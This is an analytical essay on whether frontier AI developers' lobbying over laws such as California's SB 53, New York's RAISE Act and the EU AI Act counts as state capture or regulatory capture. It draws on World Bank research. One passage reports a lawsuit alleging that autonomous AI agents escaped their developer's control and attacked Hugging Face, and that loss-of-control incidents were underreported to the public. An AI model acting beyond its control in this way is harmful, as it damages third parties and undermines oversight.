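# State capture or regulatory capture: how to describe frontier AI developers' lobbying over the rules that govern them

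## The two terms and the AI rules in dispute

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the usual examples. Over the past few years, legislators in California, New York, Washington and Brussels have been writing rules for these companies. The companies lobby the legislators, comment on drafts, help write technical standards and fund election campaigns. When a developer helps write the law that will govern it, most critics call this "regulatory capture", an old term in American economics and political science. Some call it "state capture", a term that economists at the World Bank and another development bank introduced in 2000 to describe what firms were doing to governments in the former Soviet bloc.

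*State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann's statement to a South African judicial inquiry, defines state capture as the efforts of firms or individuals to shape the formation of laws and rules by giving officials illicit private gains. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) says regulatory capture happens when an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

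The definitions of state capture and regulatory capture don't separate them by whether the capture happens in a parliament or an agency. Carpenter and Moss included "in law or application" in their definition of regulatory capture, so a statute can be a case of it. The World Bank economists distinguished making rules from applying them in order to separate state capture from administrative corruption, in which firms pay officials to bend existing rules. Illicit payment is a more promising way to tell state capture from regulatory capture, though that distinction has also blurred. *State Capture Matters* (Kaufmann, 2024) holds that state capture often proceeds by legal means, because the captors may have shaped the laws that determine what is legal.

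### What turns on the name

State capture in the original sense is a kind of corruption in which an official takes a bribe. Regulatory capture can happen without anyone breaking a law. It is wrong because the resulting rule serves the industry at the public's expense.

So the two charges need different evidence. Anyone who alleges state capture in the original sense has to identify the private gain and the official who received it. For regulatory capture, Carpenter and Moss don't require a payment, but they do require a falsifiable account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused a good part of the shift. This standard is hard to meet, because a law that suits OpenAI might do so by accident or because a sensible law happens to suit the company.

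The remedies also differ, though less clearly. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2000), in *Seize the State, Seize the Day*, wanted reformers to steer firms towards more legitimate kinds of influence through more transparency, political accountability and economic competition. For regulatory capture, the remedy depends largely on how strong the capture is. In what Carpenter and Moss call strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new regime. In weak capture, special interests have reduced the regulation's value, but the public is still better off with it than without it, so it makes sense to repair it.

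In the AI debate, the term "regulatory capture" already supports quite different advice. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the risk of capture as one reason not to set up a central government regulator for AI. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) says that letting OpenAI, Anthropic and Google significantly influence policy can count as regulatory capture, and concludes that workers should lobby as well. Carpenter and Moss complain that people who allege capture very often go on to demand that the government abandon the regulation. That demand is awkward in the case of AI, since some of the companies and investors suspected of capture would be happy with no regulation.

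### Whose influence?

"Frontier developer" also has a legal meaning. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the California statute, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning. A developer becomes a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. New York has borrowed both definitions almost unchanged, and as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out, a company that only uses, hosts or builds on other firms' models falls outside them. (DWT is a law firm.)

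Figures for "AI industry" spending usually cover many more donors than the frontier developers. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts gifts to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections at over $180 million. The donors include OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI as individuals, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, trains no frontier models. The Center, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, also counts the chip maker Nvidia as part of the industry. This broad definition is reasonable for the Center's purpose of showing how few people supply the money, but the total doesn't separate out what the developers spent, which makes it a poor basis for deciding whether they have captured their regulators.

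These groups also want different things. An investor may hold shares in dozens of companies, most of them too small to fall under the California definition. Nvidia sells chips to anyone training a model and worries about export controls. Trade groups represent members who may disagree with each other. The developers are divided too. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) traces the midterm spending to political divisions within the industry. A claim of capture has to identify who is doing the capturing, and "the AI industry" is often too vague an answer.

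### The rules most in dispute

Five rules, or groups of rules, come up again and again.

- SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow a written safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, undergo outside audits and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm.
- SB 53, the California law in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and requires all frontier developers to publish a report with each new model and to notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days.
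- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes much the same duties but shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours and lets a state agency write further rules.
- The EU AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and requires providers of the most powerful ones to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure; it also sets separate duties for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring.
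- Federal preemption would override some or all of the American state laws, with or without national duties in their place.

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, as a stricter version of SB 53. Much of the difference is that SB 1047 would have required developers to be careful, while SB 53 requires them to be open. SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, but the developer writes that framework and sets its thresholds.

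SB 53 covers "catastrophic risks", which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. New York uses the same definition. It adds fines that start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for repeat violations, according to DWT.

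Preemption is a legal mechanism that several quite different proposals use. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also forbid the states to legislate on a subject at all. A president can't preempt state law alone. The executive order that President Trump signed on December 11, 2025 therefore directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains.

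Congress has since produced drafts that pair preemption with federal duties. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes one that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in the House in June 2026. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A Senate draft goes further on both counts. It would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A developer that lobbies for "preemption" might therefore be asking for a weak national rule, a strong one or none.

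### The life of a rule

A legislature writes a statute, an agency fills in the details, experts turn the general wording into technical standards or codes, and someone enforces the result. Companies can try to influence any of these stages.

The California Legislature's (2025) analysis of SB 53 lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source, and no developers: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Yet according to the statute's findings, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, which the law then made compulsory for the large ones. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that technology companies promote standards that mirror what they already do, knowing that rivals with fewer resources will struggle to comply. SB 53 fits the first part of that warning fairly well, but not the second, since the framework duty exempts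 any developer under the $500 million threshold.

Small choices of wording matter a lot at this stage. One clause of SB 53 makes loss of control over a model a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Without that condition, developers might have much more to report. But no one can tell from the wording alone who asked for it.

The RAISE Act lets New York's Department of Financial Services adopt rules "as needed", a power that SB 53 doesn't give to the California agency in charge. The department can also agree with a developer on a different schedule for reporting the risks of models in internal use. The large developers will pay the running costs of the new oversight office in proportionate shares. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported on the office's first full-time appointment in September 2026.

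Technical standards and codes matter most in Europe. EU legislation leaves much of its technical content to harmonised standards, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft in committees that include industry experts. A product that meets such a standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Independent experts also drafted a code of practice for general-purpose models in 2024 and 2025, with comments from developers and many others. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. California gives industry a similar but smaller opening by requiring a large developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", which presumably depend on what the industry agrees on.

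Enforcement has only just begun. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July intrusion in which about 700 autonomous AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but told the public of only 27. Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance provisions, which apply to all businesses. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major lab has identified. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), he also said that OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general's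 office to "advance strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". OpenAI may therefore be discussing future rules with the official who is suing it.

### Lobbying and election money

Lobbying means contacting officials, through a company's own staff or hired specialists, to influence what they decide. It is legal in the United States, where federal lobbyists must register and report their clients, the sums involved and the issues they worked on, but not what they said. Lobbying can affect a rule at any stage, because legislators, agency staff and prosecutors all meet with lobbyists.

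Campaign spending comes earlier and aims to influence who holds office. Federal law forbids companies to give money directly to candidates for Congress and caps what individuals may give. Since 2010, when the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United v. FEC*, political committees called super PACs have been able to raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided that they give nothing to candidates and don't coordinate their spending with them. The money buys advertisements for or against a candidate and doesn't go to the candidate personally, which matters when judging whether anyone received an illicit private gain.

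A super PAC has to name its donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit group that keeps its own donors secret. Such groups can also spend on elections directly. Americans call this "dark money". Election money is usually aimed at the legislature, which writes the statute, but it can also be spent on races for the offices that enforce it. Both California and New York elect their attorneys general. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act in November 2026.

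Frontier AI developers' lobbying can be described in three ways. The first is as state capture, on the grounds that developers are shaping the laws themselves and spending sums that few others can match. The second is as regulatory capture, a term that has covered both the making and the application of rules since the economist George Stigler wrote about it in 1971. The third is as ordinary politics, on the grounds that companies are arguing openly for the laws they want, often against each other, which the World Bank economists called "influence".

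## How the World Bank's economists defined and measured state capture

When Daniel Kaufmann arrived in Kyiv to head the World Bank's first mission to independent Ukraine, a senior official in the real estate ministry offered him the office he needed if he committed to depositing tens of thousands of dollars in a private account in Vienna. Kaufmann left the meeting and later complained to the prime minister's office. The episode fits the usual image of corruption, which Hellman and Kaufmann's *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* describes as a bureaucrat extorting bribes from people and firms too weak to refuse.

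Kaufmann and Joel Hellman, a Russia specialist at the other development bank involved, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), came to think that this image missed the main problem in the region. The businessmen who became known as oligarchs could often get officials to write the rules for them, rather than being at the officials' mercy. The two men wanted a name for this and a way to measure it.

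### The typology of 2000

Hellman and colleagues sorted firms' dealings with officials by whether the officials are making a rule or applying an existing one, and by whether the firm gives them an illicit private gain. They named three of the four resulting combinations.

| | The firm gives an official an illicit private gain | The firm gives no such gain |
|---|---|---|
| Officials are making a rule | State capture: a company pays members of parliament for their votes on a law | Influence: a trade association persuades a ministry to change a draft law |
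| Officials are applying a rule | Administrative corruption: a driver pays a police officer to avoid a traffic fine | No name in the typology: tax inspectors go easy on a firm because its owner is close to a minister |

This unnamed kind of favouritism does exist. Papadimitri and colleagues (2021), whose work Kaufmann reviews, found that American commercial banks with more political influence were less likely to face formal enforcement action.

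Whether a bribe counts as state capture or administrative corruption doesn't depend on its size or the official's rank. Hellman and Kaufmann count it as administrative corruption when a large firm pays politicians a substantial bribe to exempt it from a regulation, because the regulation itself doesn't change. By the same reasoning, a small bribe to influence a decree that a junior official is drafting would be state capture. *State Capture Analysis*, a World Bank discussion paper (Fiebelkorn 2019), says the original paper associated administrative corruption with "petty" bribery. Hellman and Kaufmann later insisted that such corruption was anything but petty.

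Influence also differed from capture in who used it. Hellman and colleagues found influence mostly among large, established firms with formal ties to the state, and these firms tended to grow faster and have more secure property rights. Newer firms turned to capture to compete with them. A firm could therefore benefit greatly from shaping the rules without bribing anyone, and it would not count as a captor under the typology.

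Hellman and Kaufmann didn't use the typology to distinguish state capture from regulatory capture. They say they drew on Stigler's work on regulatory capture, which they read as also being about how rules are formed. They thought their own concept was broader, because they took regulatory capture to concern the regulations that directly affect an industry, and state capture to cover a much wider range of laws and policies, including those that decide who owns what.

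Breadth mattered in the 1990s because governments were deciding so much at once. *State capture* (2014), an overview of the research, takes from a World Bank publication of 2000 three reasons why the region was so exposed. Governments were rewriting exceptionally many laws and transferring state wealth to private owners on an unusual scale, and almost no institution could check officials who abused their position. A firm that got a favourable clause into a privatisation law could keep its advantage for a very long time.

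### The 1999 survey

The World Bank and the EBRD measured state capture with the Business Environment and Enterprise Performance Survey, which in 1999 covered nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries from Albania to Uzbekistan. The researchers drew firms at random from business directories, with minimum quotas for each country. According to Kaufmann, they asked managers about their firm's direct experience rather than how their country compared with others, hoping to get more reliable answers.

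To measure state capture, the World Bank's economists asked each firm whether private payments to public officials had directly and significantly affected it. The survey items covered votes in parliament, presidential decrees, the central bank's handling of funds, court decisions, and contributions to political parties and election campaigns. For each country, the economists calculated the share of firms that reported an effect from each item, then averaged the shares. They classed countries with high averages as "high-capture" and those with low averages as "low-capture".

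This average shows how many firms felt the effects of capture, not how many did the capturing. To find the latter, the researchers identified firms that had given officials private benefits to influence laws, policies or regulations, and called them "captor firms".

Two of the survey items fit the typology badly. A judge who sells a ruling is usually bending an existing law, which sounds more like administrative corruption. A campaign contribution may be legal, depending on the country, and needn't enrich any official. Kaufmann nevertheless lists both among the forms of "grand corruption" that the survey used to assess state capture, so the first attempt to measure the concept was somewhat looser than the definition.

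By the late 1990s Russia, Ukraine and Azerbaijan had very high levels of capture, while the Baltic states had largely avoided it. Hellman and Kaufmann report that in the high-capture countries, captor firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were more than five times as likely to have seen their property rights become more secure. In the low-capture countries, captor firms seemed to have few advantages over other firms.

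Capture harmed other firms. The enterprise sector as a whole grew somewhat less than half as fast in high-capture countries as in low-capture ones. Property was also less secure there for the average firm, and private investment was lower. The captor firms had in effect paid the state for protection that other firms lacked. Fiebelkorn points out that capture can reinforce itself, since it gives firms without connections a good reason to start buying them.

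The comparison can't establish that capture caused the slow growth. High-capture countries also had incomplete market reforms, more concentrated political power and weaker limits on those who held it, and any of these could have slowed firms' growth. Within a country, the fastest-growing firms may simply have had the most money to spend on bribes. Similarly, Kaufmann notes that countries with more competitive politics and markets had less capture, but he says the association "obviously does not prove causality".

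Another problem is that the data consist of what managers believed and were willing to tell a stranger. A manager knows what his own firm pays but has a motive to hide it. He is less likely to know why parliament passed a law that hurt him. He might suspect bribery where there was only incompetence, or miss bribery that nobody exposed. A free press could make capture look more common by reporting it. The averages also reflect how many firms report an effect, not how much damage capture does. If one oligarch bought a single decree that gave him control of a country's gas exports, most managers might notice no direct effect on their own business.

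Slinko, Zhuravskaya and Yakovlev (2005) measured state capture without relying on managers' opinions. As Kaufmann describes their study, they counted the Russian regional laws and regulations from 1992 to 2000 that gave particular firms preferential treatment. They treated a region as more captured when its five most favoured firms received more of these favours. They found that politically powerful firms gained substantially in both the short and the long run, while capture hurt firms without power and slowed the growth of small businesses. These findings are close to those of the 1999 survey and make the survey's results much easier to believe.

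But a count of favourable laws can't show whether anyone paid for them. The Russian study therefore combines two things the 2000 typology separates, state capture and influence. Almost anyone who tries to measure state capture without relying on confessions has the same problem, because bribes are secret.

### How the payment dropped out of the definition

The survey's designers soon began to measure influence without asking about payments. In the 2002 round, they asked managers how much various groups had influenced recent national laws that affected their business. Hellman and Kaufmann then compared each firm's rating of people with close personal ties to political leaders with its rating of its own trade association, and called the gap "crony bias". A large gap means the manager thinks people with those ties have more influence than an industry body that argues its case openly.

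Kaufmann also worked on a 2004 World Economic Forum survey of executives in 104 countries, which included a few questions about capture. The responses suggested that capture was low in Scandinavia and much higher in many other countries, including the United States. Hellman and Kaufmann wrote that wealthy countries generally had little administrative bribery but a high prevalence of state capture, if its "quasi-legal forms" were included.

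Kaufmann and the economist Pedro Vicente called such practices "legal corruption" in a 2011 paper of that name. Kaufmann argues that bribery is risky where courts and prosecutors work fairly well, so a powerful firm may do better to work on changing the rules to make what it wants to do legal. This is a plausible explanation of why rich countries seem to have so little corruption when it is measured by bribery.

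Legal corruption fits awkwardly with the 2000 definition of state capture. Hellman and Kaufmann's 2018 submission to South Africa's inquiry contains both. Early on, they define state capture by the "illicit private gains" that firms give officials. A few pages later they write that state capture can often be legal, and they cite lobbying, campaign finance and financial regulation as areas where the elite in power may decide what the law allows. The two passages are consistent only if "illicit" means improper rather than illegal. Someone then has to judge which legal donations are improper, and can't rely on the law to do so, because the law may itself be captured. The submission gives no test for this. Much of what the original typology called influence could now count as capture.

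In their submission, Hellman and Kaufmann also treated state capture as a failure of institutions rather than as individual wrongdoing. They said they had never studied South Africa and wouldn't comment on its case, and they offered no advice on investigating or prosecuting state capture. Most of their proposals concern conduct that is legal in many countries. They wanted bans on anonymous political donations, limits on what companies may give, restrictions on campaign advertising, and waiting periods for officials who move into business.

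By then the World Bank had adopted a broader definition. Its *World Development Report 2017*, as Fiebelkorn quotes it, defines state capture as private actors' use of power "to shape policies or implementation in service of their narrow interest". The power may come from control over resources, threats of violence or "other forms of influence". The definition doesn't mention a payment, and it now covers shaping a rule's implementation as well as the rule itself. All four cells of the original typology's grid therefore qualify, as long as a private actor uses power for a narrow purpose.

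Fiebelkorn defends the change because the original categories are hard to tell apart in practice, as his Egyptian example shows. Ahmad Ezz was a steel tycoon and member of parliament who controlled about 65% of the local steel market. His accusers said he had improperly acquired the largest public steel company at an artificially low price, lobbied for higher tariffs on foreign competitors and encouraged parliament to pass a weakened antimonopoly law. Under the 2000 typology, an investigator would have to establish which of these acts involved an illicit gain to an official, and decide how to classify a captor who was himself an official. The 2017 definition requires only that he used his power to shape policy in his own favour.

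A looser definition has a drawback, though, because close ties between business and government don't always do harm. Fiebelkorn's counterexample is South Korea in the 1960s, where the state supported selected industries much as Middle Eastern governments did later, but with far better results. The researchers he cites credit reforms that reduced the imbalance of power and checked opportunism. Anyone who applies the 2017 definition therefore has to show that the interest served was narrow, and can't infer this from the closeness of the ties.

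Dávid-Barrett's *State capture and development* (2023) made the concept broader still, but also more demanding. She argues that captors today typically work through three "pillars". They influence how laws and policy are made, including the constitution. They control how government bodies apply policy, often by appointing allies to run them. And they disable the institutions that might hold them to account, such as courts, auditors and the media. Her examples include extending a president's term limits, permitting anonymous campaign donations, steering public contracts to friends, replacing prosecutors, cutting the audit office's budget and controlling who gets a broadcasting licence.

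South Africa under President Jacob Zuma illustrates the second and third pillars. In *Varieties of state capture*, Ismail (2025) describes how Zuma and ministers loyal to him put allies in charge of the national airline, the electricity company and the revenue service. A public inquiry later found several of these appointees complicit in state capture. The directors of public prosecutions and the public protector, an official who investigates misconduct in government, helped shield Zuma and his associates until they left office. At the revenue service, the new commissioner dismissed senior managers after false stories about a "rogue unit", and tax collection declined.

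Dávid-Barrett doesn't think state capture requires a bribe. The benefit that moves an official "need not be monetary or even explicit", and politicians who lead the capture may simply be serving themselves. But she does require evidence of the mechanism, as well as the proof of intent and action that Carpenter and Moss require for regulatory capture. Like them, she doesn't assume that whoever gained from a policy arranged it. She sees state capture as similar to regulatory capture but wider, because captors take hold of core functions of the state such as appointments, public money and the power to change the constitution. A company that had shaped every rule in its own industry and nothing else would therefore be a poor example of state capture in her sense.

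A more recent definition is vaguer, because it doesn't specify how many institutions have to be affected. In International IDEA's *State capture* (2025), a handbook definition from an intergovernmental body that promotes democracy, capture occurs when individuals or groups, inside or outside the state, influence or control state institutions so much that the institutions use public power for the captors' private interests, at the public's expense.

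Kaufmann has some sympathy for including state actors, but he warns that if researchers keep broadening the concept, nobody will be able to specify what isn't state capture, and claims about it will become impossible to falsify.

### A score for 172 countries

Kaufmann's State Capture Index, the broadest measure so far, covers 172 countries from 1996 to 2022 and combines 19 existing variables in three groups. Five variables concern the rule of law, including corruption in the legislature and the independence of the high court. Six concern political access and policy, including vote buying, the disclosure of campaign donations and how far wealth determines political power. The remaining eight describe an environment that makes capture easier: four general governance ratings and four measures of the income and wealth shares of the richest 1% and 0.1%. Kaufmann averages the variables over three-year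 periods, ranks the countries on each group from 0 (least captured) to 100 (most captured), and takes the simple average of the three ranks.

Kaufmann checked whether his measure of capture gave different results from an ordinary corruption index, and it did. For 2020 to 2022, 78 of the 172 countries ranked at least ten points higher or lower on capture than on corruption. The gaps were particularly wide for the United States, Britain, Chile and Hungary, which all looked worse on capture. The American score has risen substantially since 1996. It increased sharply after 2017, then began to reverse in the years after Donald Trump's first term.

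These gaps are hard to interpret. Inequality makes up about a sixth of the index, so a country with a very rich top 1% will score as more captured even if its rich have never influenced a law. That could account for part of the difference in the United States and Chile. Inequality may be a risk factor for capture, but it isn't itself an instance of capture. The index also includes corruption ratings, among them the one Kaufmann compares it with, and this overlap should if anything make the gaps smaller. Most of the political variables rest on experts' judgements, so the index still relies partly on perceptions, now those of country specialists rather than managers.

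Kaufmann warns that differences of less than five to eight points mean little, that others might reasonably choose different variables or weights, and that the index can't replace detailed research within a country. None of the 19 variables records whether a firm paid for a law or whether a given industry got the laws it wanted, so a high score for the United States can't show that a particular company has captured anything.

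### Is state capture always hidden and its outcome always known?

Two other claims that often appear in descriptions of state capture are not well founded, so they do not provide a reliable way to classify cases of lobbying. The first is that the private influence is never overt, which would distinguish state capture from regulatory capture. The second is that the outcome of state capture is known in advance and will almost certainly favour the captors, whereas the outcome of ordinary corruption is uncertain.

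The claim that state capture is "never overt" is usually cited to *Anticorruption in Transition*, a World Bank book of 2000 to which Hellman contributed. The book defines state capture as the result of giving officials private benefits in a way that is both illicit and non-transparent. This gives some basis for associating state capture with secrecy, but only the benefit has to be hidden. The firm's wishes may be common knowledge, and the law it bought will be published like any other. The book also defines administrative corruption by illicit and non-transparent benefits, so secrecy is a feature of corrupt dealings in general rather than of state capture in particular.

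The claim fits later versions of the concept even less well. If lobbying and campaign finance can amount to capture, then some capture happens in public, and the sums are on record. Dávid-Barrett also points out that the benefit needn't be explicit, so there may be no secret bargain to uncover.

Ismail contradicts the claim. She sorts countries by the strength of their institutions and their level of democracy, and finds that capture tends to be overt and detectable where institutions are strong and covert where they are weak. This is because captors in a country that enforces its rules have to change the rules or replace the people who run the institutions, and both leave a record in votes, appointments and consultants' reports. Where nobody enforces the rules, captors can ignore them and settle matters privately.

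One of Ismail's cases is Samsung, the South Korean conglomerate, which has been accused several times of bribing prosecutors, judges and other officials with cash or well-paid jobs for their relatives. You (2017), whose account Ismail follows, argues that anti-corruption reforms pushed the company away from bribery and towards control over the rules on corporate governance, tax and inheritance, so that the founding family could keep its hold on the firm. If so, stricter enforcement moved Samsung from hidden payments to a more visible kind of influence, which fits Kaufmann and Vicente's argument.

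Ismail's finding needs some caution because it rests on a small number of cases. Researchers can only study capture that somebody has detected, so the sample would miss any that was successfully concealed in well-run countries. Her classification is also rough. South Africa is her other main example of strong institutions, yet it stood at only the 41st percentile for government effectiveness in the data she uses, level with Sri Lanka and below Serbia. She acknowledges that the figures won't always match her reading of the cases. Her term "overt" covers the appointments and rule changes, but the deals behind them may stay private for years. Even so, one well-documented case of capture through open, formal channels is enough to refute "never".

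The original definitions don't support the claim about outcomes, which seems to circulate without any source. Hellman and Kaufmann defined state capture as "efforts" to shape the formation of laws and administrative corruption as "attempts" to alter how officials apply them. Both words allow for failure, so a firm that bribed six legislators and lost the vote would still have engaged in state capture. In the 1999 survey, captor firms in low-capture countries gained little from their payments.

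Ordinary corruption isn't especially uncertain either. Kaufmann's early surveys in Ukraine and Russia listed "bribe fees" for permits, phone lines and loans, with the Russian fees averaging about twice the Ukrainian ones. When a service has an established price, the buyer presumably knows roughly what he will get for his money.

Even notorious captors have sometimes failed. Zuma's government wanted to buy a nuclear plant from Russia's state nuclear company at a greatly inflated price, and some speculated that a mining firm owned by his business allies, the Gupta family, would supply the uranium. The media and civil society groups helped stop the purchase. They also prevented the looting of the fund that invests public employees' pensions, which was worth more than a trillion rand. Capture can also decline across a whole country. Kaufmann's index shows that it rose sharply in Armenia and then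 fell substantially.

The claim is closer to the truth under the newer definitions. If state capture occurs only when institutions already serve the captors' interests, as International IDEA defines it, then every case is a success for the captors, because failed attempts don't count. But this is true by definition, so it doesn't help predict the next vote. Anyone who uses the term this way must first show that the captors got what they wanted.

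## The case for calling it state capture

The case for applying this label to AI developers needs one of the later definitions, under which a company can capture a state by legal means rather than bribery. Most of the people whose arguments support the case don't use the term "state capture", but Späth and Molinero Junior (2025) apply it to large American technology companies, including AI labs, in *Infrastructural Capture*.

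### Rules written for the first time

Hellman and Kaufmann thought that states redrafting "the basic rules of the game" were especially exposed to capture, because the advantages firms gain at that point tend to last. Hellman called his explanation for why they last "partial reform equilibrium". Many governments freed markets and sold state companies but were slow to build the institutions that a market needs. The firms that profited from the half-finished reform then used their influence to block the rest.

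Hellman and Kaufmann were writing about post-communist economies, so applying their argument to AI extends it. Legislators are now deciding for the first time what a frontier developer must disclose, who checks it and when it has to pay for harm. By early 2026 Congress had not regulated AI "in any meaningful way", according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026) describes the lobbying as a fight over who "builds, controls, and profits from AI". If the developers get light rules now, they will have the money and the motive to defend them later, as the winners of partial reform did.

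Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, give another reason why early choices might stick, though they don't write about state capture. They borrow the programmers' idea of "technical debt", in which each shortcut in a piece of software makes the next change harder, until the team has to stop and rebuild. In their view, the federal government is racing to regulate frontier AI and taking similar shortcuts by stretching laws meant for other industries and purposes. They want Congress to rebuild the system and set up a new expert agency. If they are right, a bad rule can persist even if no company fights to keep it.

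Their argument also exposes a weakness in the analogy, because it shows how much existing law applies to AI. California, for example, is suing OpenAI under a general unfair-competition statute. A post-Soviet government in the early 1990s had to decide who owned the factories and how courts, companies and elections would work, all at once, whereas an AI statute governs one industry and leaves the constitution and most property law unchanged.

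There is little sign yet that any advantage developers gain will be permanent. Members of Congress are already drafting bills to override state laws that passed only in 2025. Preemption is the most likely source of a lasting advantage, since it would stop the states from correcting a weak national rule, but the House draft of June 2026 would do so for only three years. Hellman and Kaufmann treated a period of new rules as a time of high risk and strong incentives, and that part of their account does apply to AI.

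### Who wrote the rules

Carney (2026), a columnist for the conservative *Washington Examiner*, argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that industry doesn't need to capture AI regulation because "Big Business has custody, as the father of the regulations". Capture means taking something from someone else, and a company can't take what it made. Carney calls the result "regulatory robbery". His argument supports the state capture label only indirectly, by rejecting the main alternative.

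Developers' lobbying can be called state capture if regulatory capture begins only after a law has passed. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) defines regulatory capture as a company that can't repeal a law taking control of the people who enforce it. The column's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline to compete with the existing ones. Under this definition, a developer that helps draft a statute isn't engaged in regulatory capture, and state capture, which concerns how laws are made, looks like the right name for what it is doing.

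This reasoning fits Kaufmann's distinction between captors, who are "shapers" of the rules, and firms that bribe their way around the rules, which are only "takers". He thinks shaping the rules may do society many times more harm than evading them.

Whether AI companies write the rules can't settle which label is right, because the Alpena News column defines regulatory capture more narrowly than scholars do. In a line that Hellman and Kaufmann quote, Stigler wrote that industry acquires regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", so his description covers writing rules as well as administering them. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* makes the same observation as Carney, that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the AI companies they mean to regulate, and those companies often end up writing the rules. But it calls this "a textbook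 case of regulatory capture".

Whether the developers write the rules themselves depends on the rule. The agreement that technology executives signed at the White House on September 29, 2026 is probably the best example for Carney's side. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes it as a "morally binding" commitment, also signed by President Trump, that recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. Görgen concludes that self-regulation has become state policy. But the agreement isn't a law, so it can't override the statutes in California and New York, and a later president could drop it.

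SB 53 is a more mixed case, since the large developers had more to do with creating the practice behind it than with writing the statute. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) argues from the left and shares the worry about who writes the rules. He thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but he doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

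Some critics infer who wrote a policy from its wording alone. Pearls and Irritations' *Trump is replacing capitalism with cronyism* quotes a federal text which says that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing" of new AI models, and says the text reflects the influence of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. The clause suits them, but a president who dislikes regulation might have wanted it anyway.

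### How far the companies reach into the state

The term "regulatory capture" may be too narrow for what the AI companies do. Späth and Molinero Junior describe a loop in which a government agency outsources a job that a technology company can do better and comes to depend on the company. This dependence gives the company political leverage, which it uses to win the next round of outsourcing. They distinguish this from ordinary privatisation, in which the state hands over tasks but keeps the decisions. They point out that the oil companies of the last century had great influence in Washington, but the government never ran on their systems.

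Microsoft, Google and Nvidia also help to pay for a program that places AI specialists in congressional offices, including offices that work on AI regulation. The placements are relevant to who writes AI law, but they don't show what the specialists did in those offices.

Späth and Molinero Junior's most detailed legislative case is the GENIUS Act of July 2025, which regulates stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. They say the act follows points that Trump's AI and crypto adviser, David Sacks, had argued in public. They also say it exempts Musk's company X and removes stablecoins from the oversight of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had been investigating payment systems run by Meta and similar firms. If they are right, some technology companies can shape laws well outside their own industry, as Dávid-Barrett's concept of state capture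 requires. Musk and Meta both develop frontier models, but the case is mostly circumstantial and provides no evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic.

Späth and Molinero Junior conclude with a fairly cautious forecast that these dependencies may grow into state capture if nobody intervenes. They cite the World Bank paper of 2000 for their definition of state capture, but omit the illicit payment that the paper's definition includes.

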